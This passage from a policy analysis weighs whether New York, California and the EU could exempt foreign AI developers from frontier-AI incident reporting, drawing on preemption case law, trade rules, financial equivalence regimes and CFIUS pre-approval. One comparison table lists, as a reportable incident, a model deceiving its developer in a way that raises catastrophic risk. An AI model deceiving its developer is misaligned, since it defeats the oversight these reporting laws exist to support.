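| General exceptions (Article XIV) | Weak, because the list has no link to safety | Stronger, if officials apply the criteria evenly |
| Security exception (Article XIV bis) | Weak without a war or comparable crisis | Probably unnecessary |

### What a US state may decide about foreign countries

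The US Constitution creates a different problem for New York. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and the Supreme Court has stopped states from interfering with federal foreign policy, even through ordinary business regulation.

In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court considered a June 1996 Massachusetts law that limited state purchases from a list of companies doing business in Burma, then under military rule. State agencies could generally buy from a listed company only if comparable bids were more than 10 percent higher. Three months later, Congress passed its own sanctions, let the President adjust or lift them, and directed him to work with other countries on a common approach.

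The justices all agreed that the federal law displaced the state one. Massachusetts penalised companies that Congress had chosen not to penalise, and the President could not offer Burma relief from the state's penalties in exchange for reforms. The EU and Japan had also complained to the WTO about the Massachusetts law, and the Court treated the dispute as evidence that the state was hindering the President.

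*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is closer to AI reporting because it concerned a state disclosure duty. California wanted to help Holocaust victims and their families claim unpaid benefits, so it required insurers operating in the state to publish details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. But the federal government had negotiated agreements with Germany and other countries that favoured voluntary settlement through an international commission. The Court struck down the Californian law by five votes to four, holding that it interfered with the President's policy. The dissenters objected that none of the agreements addressed disclosure.

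A state list of trusted countries could cause similar conflicts. If New York listed only the four CFIUS countries, the UAE, which Washington promoted in its export rules in 2026, could ask why New York still distrusted its developers. Federal officials couldn't offer the UAE a place on New York's list in a negotiation. If New York instead listed a country that Washington was pressing over its technology rules, the listing would weaken that pressure.

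New York has good arguments on its side. No federal statute yet governs frontier AI reports, so *Crosby* does not apply directly. *Garamendi* rested on formal agreements with foreign governments, and the Court described such cases as a narrow category in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A general policy of friendliness towards allies may not be enough to displace a state law.

States also name foreign countries in other laws. Florida restricts property purchases by many people from China and several other countries, and in November 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the law, partly because the people challenging it lacked standing. State insurance regulators list foreign jurisdictions whose reinsurers can post less collateral. But Congress has given states broad authority over insurance, and federal negotiators have made insurance agreements with the EU and Britain, while states have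 no comparable arrangement for AI.

The rewritten clause avoids a list of allies but could still conflict with *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968). In that case, the Court struck down Oregon's application of a law that let people abroad inherit property only if their own country met certain conditions. State judges had used the law to examine whether communist governments respected property rights in practice. The Court had earlier allowed a simpler California law that required the foreign country to give Americans the same right to inherit.

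New York would therefore be safer checking whether a foreign statute requires a report within 72 hours than investigating whether the foreign regulator is honest. But a useful exemption depends on someone reading the reports, and the statute alone doesn't show that anyone does. Congress could resolve this conflict by authorising states to make findings about foreign regulators, or by having a federal department make them.

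A lawsuit over the exemption is realistic. A developer that lost out to an exempt competitor could sue, and so could the Justice Department, which President Trump ordered in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A court that objected to New York's exemption might strike down only the exemption, so that all covered developers had to report, or it might strike down more of the law. The legislature should say in the statute that the reporting duties remain in force if a court strikes down the exemption.

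### What the EU may do for one third country

The EU's treaties give it exclusive authority over trade in services with other countries, so France could not exempt American developers by itself. The Commission also has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can adjust the compute threshold, but it can't waive reporting for one country. To do that, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, would have to amend the Act.

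EU law would do little to help a foreign developer denied an exemption. When the EU temporarily excused airlines from surrendering emissions allowances for flights to and from most non-member countries, it left out flights to and from Switzerland. Swiss International Air Lines argued that this was unequal treatment, but in 2016 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the claim, holding that the EU does not have to treat all non-member countries equally. The Court also does not normally review EU laws for compliance with WTO agreements, so a developer in Singapore, for example, would need its government to bring a case at the WTO.

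A French developer might have a better claim if the EU exempted only its American competitors. The developer could argue that the exemption violated the general principle of equal treatment in EU law, although the Court of Justice usually gives legislators wide discretion in such cases.

The EU's trade agreements with Japan and Britain also contain most-favoured-nation commitments on services, subject to exceptions. Either country could therefore ask for whatever the EU gave the United States.

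European courts have been less tolerant of favourable treatment when it puts people's rights at risk. In 2015 and 2020, the Court of Justice struck down two Commission decisions that had let companies send personal data to the United States under special arrangements. It held that American law did not give Europeans' data protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. The AI Act, unlike data protection law, does not expressly require that standard, so the rulings would not automatically defeat an exemption from incident reports. But the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU would find it hard to explain why American developers should stop reporting to the AI Office when no US federal law requires them to report at home.

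## Lighter duties short of a full exemption

A legislature that can't justify a full exemption can still reduce the work of reporting. Suppose New York wants to lighten the reporting duties of a large Toronto laboratory that sells model access in Manhattan. The table lists five options, from the least relief to the most. Under the last two, the laboratory would still report every incident and get relief only from its quarterly summaries of internal-use risk.

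| Relief | What the laboratory does | What New York receives, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter form | Files a brief report and adds details if officials ask | Basic facts within 72 hours, the rest on request |
| One report for several regulators | Fills in one form and sends it to every office at once | The full form, by the shortest deadline that applies |
| Substituted compliance | Reports to another regulator under an equivalent law | Nothing, unless the other regulator passes the report on |
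| Pre-approval of the company | Passes a detailed check, then files less often | A large file at the start, then incident reports and perhaps a yearly summary |
| Waiver that officials can withdraw | Stops sending summaries until officials tell it to resume | Incident reports only, until the waiver ends |

### Shorter forms

Investors can report an acquisition to CFIUS in a short form called a declaration, which carries no fee and takes 30 days to assess. A full notice takes 45 days, plus up to 45 more if the committee investigates. According to Kirkland & Ellis, CFIUS cleared 66 percent of declarations in 2025, down from 78 percent in 2024. When it asked for a full notice instead, the parties usually lost more time than if they had filed one first. The short form therefore helps investors with simple cases, and it works only because officials can still demand a full notice.

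AI incident reports are already short. According to the statutory text on CounselStack, California's form has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report. Finding and investigating incidents takes more work than filling in the form, and a shorter form wouldn't reduce that work.

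The quarterly summaries could be cut back more. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page explains that California already lets a large developer replace the three-month timetable with another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. A developer from any country can use this option. New York could go further and accept a one-line statement that nothing material has changed since the last summary.

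### One form for four reports

The three state laws are similar enough that a single form could cover them all. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that they share the same scope, definitions and core obligations. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes New York's law as quite similar to California's, except that it requires faster incident reports and more detailed safety frameworks. New York and Illinois probably require much the same four items as California.

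The EU's Code of Practice requires more of the companies that sign it. They must describe the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's role, any safeguards that failed, and their own response, and they must analyse the root cause. They must also send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
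|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Contents | Four items | Probably the same four | Probably the same four | Those items, plus victims, causes, failed safeguards and response |
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | No report | No report | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, no harm yet | Report | Report | Report | Probably no report |

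One form could cover all four, with a first page for California's items and a longer European part to follow. The developer would send the first page to every office by the shortest deadline. If an incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, the shortest deadline would be the EU's two days, so California would hear about it 13 days sooner than its own law requires.

California's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident and New York's from a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A shared form would need to record both dates, or regulators could later dispute whether the report was on time.

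Even with a shared form, developers would need to know which authorities should receive each report, because the EU and the states define reportable incidents differently. Under the state definitions summarised in KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, a developer whose model weights were stolen without injury would report to the EU but not to any of the states. If its model had deceived it but had not yet hurt anybody, it would report to the states and probably not to the EU.

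The developer could send both reports to everyone, but it might hesitate. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law, but the exemption may not cover reports of events that don't meet the definition of a critical safety incident. A clause protecting voluntary reports would remove this concern.

Regulators could create the form without deciding whom to trust. California's statute lists what its form must include and does not rule out additional questions. New York's office can make rules on how the state's law works, though it can't move a deadline that the legislature set. The form would save a laboratory in Brooklyn as much work as one in Toronto, so it would not give foreign developers an advantage.

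California may soon ask for more information. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards, require independent testing and allow emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature adopts them, a form designed around today's four items would need revising within a year or two.

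### What regulators may pass on

Regulators need no new powers if developers send copies to every office themselves, but if a developer reports only once, the regulator that receives the report must be legally able to forward it.

California's law allows the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general to send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". They must first seriously consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list does not mention foreign governments, and "state agencies" probably means California's own. A California official who received a warning about Australian hospitals would therefore have clear authority to tell the US government, but no clear authority to tell Australia's. From January 2027 the office must also produce a yearly report on incidents, but the information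 in it will be anonymised and aggregated, and the report would arrive too late to act as a warning.

European officials have a clearer route because Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It is uncertain whether the Commission could make such an arrangement with a single American state.

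AI safety institutes differ because they mostly receive information by agreement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Those agreements partly determine what the centre can share, and federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI with the companies' cooperation, which set a precedent for sharing test results. However, neither institute is designated to receive incident reports under the state laws.

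The statute behind CFIUS offers useful wording for a sharing clause. It lets the committee give allied and partner governments information about deals when national security requires it, as long as those governments keep it confidential. A state or federal AI law could do the same for urgent incident reports. A list of trusted countries may be better used for this than for exemptions, because a government's reliability matters a great deal when it receives a description of an unpatched software flaw.

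### California's clause for federal rules

SB 53 contains a form of substituted compliance, in which a developer meets one government's rule by following another's. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and its purpose is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

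A developer that wants to use the designated rule must declare this to the office. It then complies with California's incident-reporting section to the extent that it complies with the federal rule. If it violates the federal rule, it also violates California law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can withdraw its declaration and return to the state system. The office must cancel the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

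The clause covers only incident reporting, so a large developer would still have to send California its summaries of internal-use risk. The clause also doesn't require that California receive the federal incident reports, so the state could be responsible for punishing a missed report but have no way to know it was missing. A drafter who reuses the clause should require the federal office to send California each report, or at least a list of the developers that have reported.

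California does not appear to have used the clause. The Office of Emergency Services' reporting page mentions no designated federal rule, and there is little to designate. According to CSIS, a federal order in June 2026 created only a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release. Such testing is different from reporting what goes wrong after release. Governor Newsom complained in November that the federal government had failed to create any meaningful oversight.

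The FRONTIER Act could be the first candidate, since its incident reporting is stricter than California's. As introduced, though, the bill would override the state's duty, so the clause would have no effect. The clause would matter more under Representative Trahan's November version, which would preserve stricter state laws. But California's plans to expand its duty could keep the clause from applying, because a federal rule that matches the current duty might not match the expanded one.

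In its summary of the state laws, KPMG mentions an "option to defer to federal laws/guidance" and doubts whether it would reduce the risk of a federal challenge to them. None of the laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU appears to accept a foreign regime in place of its own incident reports. California's clause covers only federal rules, so the state could not designate the EU's AI Act even if its requirements were identical to California's. The closest proposal, Illinois bill SB 3444, would accept EU requirements only as a way to qualify for the bill's liability protection.

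The EU gives companies some choice over how they comply. A company that hasn't signed the Code of Practice, such as Meta, can comply with the Act by other means if it shows the Commission that they are adequate. It might propose the procedures it already follows under New York law, but it would still have to send its reports to the AI Office.

### What derivatives regulators required

Financial regulators have much more experience accepting foreign rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to regulate companies that deal in swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments linked to something such as an interest rate. Many of the largest dealers were foreign banks that also had regulators at home.

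In December 2013 the CFTC found some of the rules in Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland comparable to its own. Dealers there could follow those rules instead of the American ones. The CFTC compared the rules subject by subject, so it could accept a country's standards for risk management without accepting the rest of its rules. It looked for similar results rather than identical wording. Dealers remained registered in the United States, and the CFTC expected direct access to their books and records.

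The commission was particularly careful about reporting. A central purpose of the new law was to let officials see who owed what to whom, which they could not do when Lehman Brothers collapsed. The CFTC's 2013 guidance let firms report trades under foreign rules instead of American ones only if the commission had direct access to the data held abroad. When the commission accepted foreign capital rules for some dealers in 2024, it still required copies of the financial reports those dealers filed at home.

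The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates swaps linked to individual securities, also needs an agreement on supervision and enforcement with the foreign regulator. A foreign dealer that registers with the Commission must get a lawyer's opinion that the dealer can legally hand over its records. This requirement addresses the risk that secrecy or privacy laws in the dealer's home country forbid the disclosure, which a comparison of statutes can miss.

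If New York followed this model for AI, it would compare each kind of incident separately. It could probably accept the EU's two-day reports on critical infrastructure. Reports of deaths would be harder to accept, because the European code allows ten days and New York allows three. California, which allows 15 days, could accept every deadline in the code if its equivalence clause covered foreign rules.

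New York would also need real-time access to the European reports, as the CFTC wanted for trade data. If the AI Office received the Toronto laboratory's report and forwarded it a month later, New York's hospitals would have had no warning, even though the laboratory had complied with an equivalent law.

### Two data decisions that failed

The EU's data adequacy system shows how a finding about another country can fail. European companies can freely send personal data to a country if the Commission finds that the country protects the data adequately. The Commission must look beyond the country's privacy statute to its surveillance laws, its courts and the independence of its data regulator. It must review each decision at least every four years, and can suspend or repeal one if protection gets worse, but not retroactively.

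Safe Harbour, adopted in 2000, was the first of the two American decisions that the EU's Court of Justice struck down. It let American companies receive European data if they declared that they would follow a set of privacy principles. The Court ruled it invalid in 2015 because companies had to set the principles aside whenever these conflicted with American national security demands, and the Commission had not established that American law limited those demands or gave Europeans an effective remedy.

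The second decision, Privacy Shield, followed in 2016 and added an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. In 2020 the Court found that this official was not independent enough and couldn't bind the intelligence agencies. More than 5,000 companies had joined Privacy Shield, and they lost it without a transition period. The EU's General Court upheld a third arrangement in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

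An AI reporting exemption could have the same weakness as Safe Harbour. A developer might promise in good faith to pass on every incident report, and then its government might classify one. Before relying on another country's reports, officials in New York or Brussels would need to know whether that country's security agencies could stop a report from being sent abroad, and whether anyone could object.

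A transition plan would be simpler for AI reports than it was for personal data. If a court struck down New York's acceptance of European reports, a laboratory could send its next report directly to New York. It would only need the New York form on hand and staff who knew how to use it.

### Known investors

Pre-approval relies on what officials know about a particular company. The most developed proposal, the US Treasury's Known Investor Program, concerns acquisitions. A foreign investor would give CFIUS information about itself before it had a deal to file, so officials could later concentrate on the deal.

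The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) lists 15 eligibility questions, beginning with whether the applicant is a foreign person at all. The others cover these points:

- **Filing record.** The investor has submitted at least three separate transactions in the past three years and CFIUS has finished with at least one. It expects to submit another within 12 months.
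- **Compliance.** In the past five years CFIUS has not notified the investor or its parent of a material misstatement, a false certification or a material breach of an agreement or order.
- **Ownership.** Adversary governments and parties on certain US restricted lists hold no more than 10 percent and can't appoint a director. No other company based in an adversary country, and no national of one, holds more than 25 percent.
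- **Location and people.** Neither the investor nor its parent has its headquarters in an adversary country, and no director or officer is located there or is a national of one. No more than half the staff work in such countries, and the investor's factories and research sites aren't all there.
- **Restricted lists and suppliers.** The investor and its parent are not on the lists themselves. As far as the investor knows, it uses no components, equipment or infrastructure from companies on certain of them.

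The adversary countries include China, Russia and Iran. Only the first two points concern conduct, and the rest are mostly about the investor's ties to those countries. Still, the programme treats allies more evenly than the excepted-investor test does. A French or Japanese fund could qualify, even though neither France nor Japan is on the CFIUS list of excepted states.

An excepted investor can have up to a quarter of its board from outside the trusted states, but a single director or officer with an adversary country's nationality would disqualify a known investor. If Laleh, the Iranian-born engineer with Canadian and British citizenship, joined the board of a Toronto fund, the fund would become ineligible for known investor status, however good its record.

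An eligible investor would then fill in a long questionnaire. Treasury asks about everyone who holds more than 5 percent of the investor, its voting rules, its directors and officers, its partners, its recent American investments and its links to adversary countries. The investor must certify that its answers are complete and accurate. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, says the requirements go well beyond a typical CFIUS filing and expects the main beneficiaries to be frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low-risk.

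The benefits are less definite. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that participation would not guarantee approval or remove any duty to file. Treasury itself asked the public what benefits the programme should offer. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official responsible, said in September 2026 that the programme was still a pilot and should go live early in 2027. He said it would not "formally change the timetable" but should make reviews faster, according to The National's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026).

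It is unclear whether the programme will save more work than it creates. About 70 percent of transactions over the past five years already cleared in the first 30 or 45 days, so many investors have little delay to avoid. An investor that files ten deals a year might gain a lot from answering questions about itself only once, but an investor that averages one a year, the minimum to qualify, would gain less and would have to keep its answers current. Kirkland & Ellis also ask whether the programme will just move the burden earlier.

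The comparison is worse for AI developers, because a questionnaire on that scale would take more work than the four-item incident form it would let them avoid. If New York reduced a developer's internal-use summaries from four a year to one, the company would save only three documents a year. The office could instead judge developers by what it already knows, such as whether they submitted their summaries on time and reported incidents promptly. A company that waited 29 days to tell a government about a breach, as OpenAI did in Australia, would not qualify, although it would under a test based only on being American.

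New developers would have no reporting record. The Known Investor Program deals with this by admitting only repeat filers, but a similar rule requiring three past incidents would make no sense for an AI developer. Two years of summaries filed on time would be a better qualification. Developers from any country could meet it, which would also help under the GATS article on recognition.

### Validated data centres

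Export control also uses pre-approval. BIS can make a company a validated end user, which lets suppliers ship it specified goods without a separate licence each time. BIS extended this approach to data centres in 2024. Applicants had to describe their security and their customers, and accept inspections.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have split validated end user status in two, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. Companies from the United States and certain allies could have gained "universal" status, with one authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere. Companies from other countries outside the arms-embargoed group could have gained "national" status, which covered only specified locations. A Polish company could therefore have earned approval through its own security, but not the wider approval open to a French company.

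Under validated status, officials no longer see the licences, but in return they can inspect the site. An AI regulator could ask for similar access to a developer's incident logs. It might learn more from one visit a year than from four summaries, but it would need staff who could read the logs.

### Withdrawing a waiver

Pre-approval can end quickly. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, had validated status for their chip factories in China, which let them import American equipment without individual licences. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the status in 120 days. It said this would close a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, and did not accuse either company of breaking the conditions.

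That much notice suits a factory that orders machines months ahead. Officials should be able to end an AI reporting waiver much faster, because a developer can send a summary within days. The officials would give reasons and ask for the first summary within perhaps 30 days.

Deciding when to withdraw the waiver is harder. If New York stopped receiving summaries from the Toronto laboratory, it might not learn that the laboratory had begun using a far more capable model internally. Some events should therefore end the waiver automatically, including a late incident report, a change of control, or a new model trained with several times the computing power of the last one. The laboratory would have to notify the office of each event, so even the most generous relief on the list would require a short notice in place of the reports it removed.
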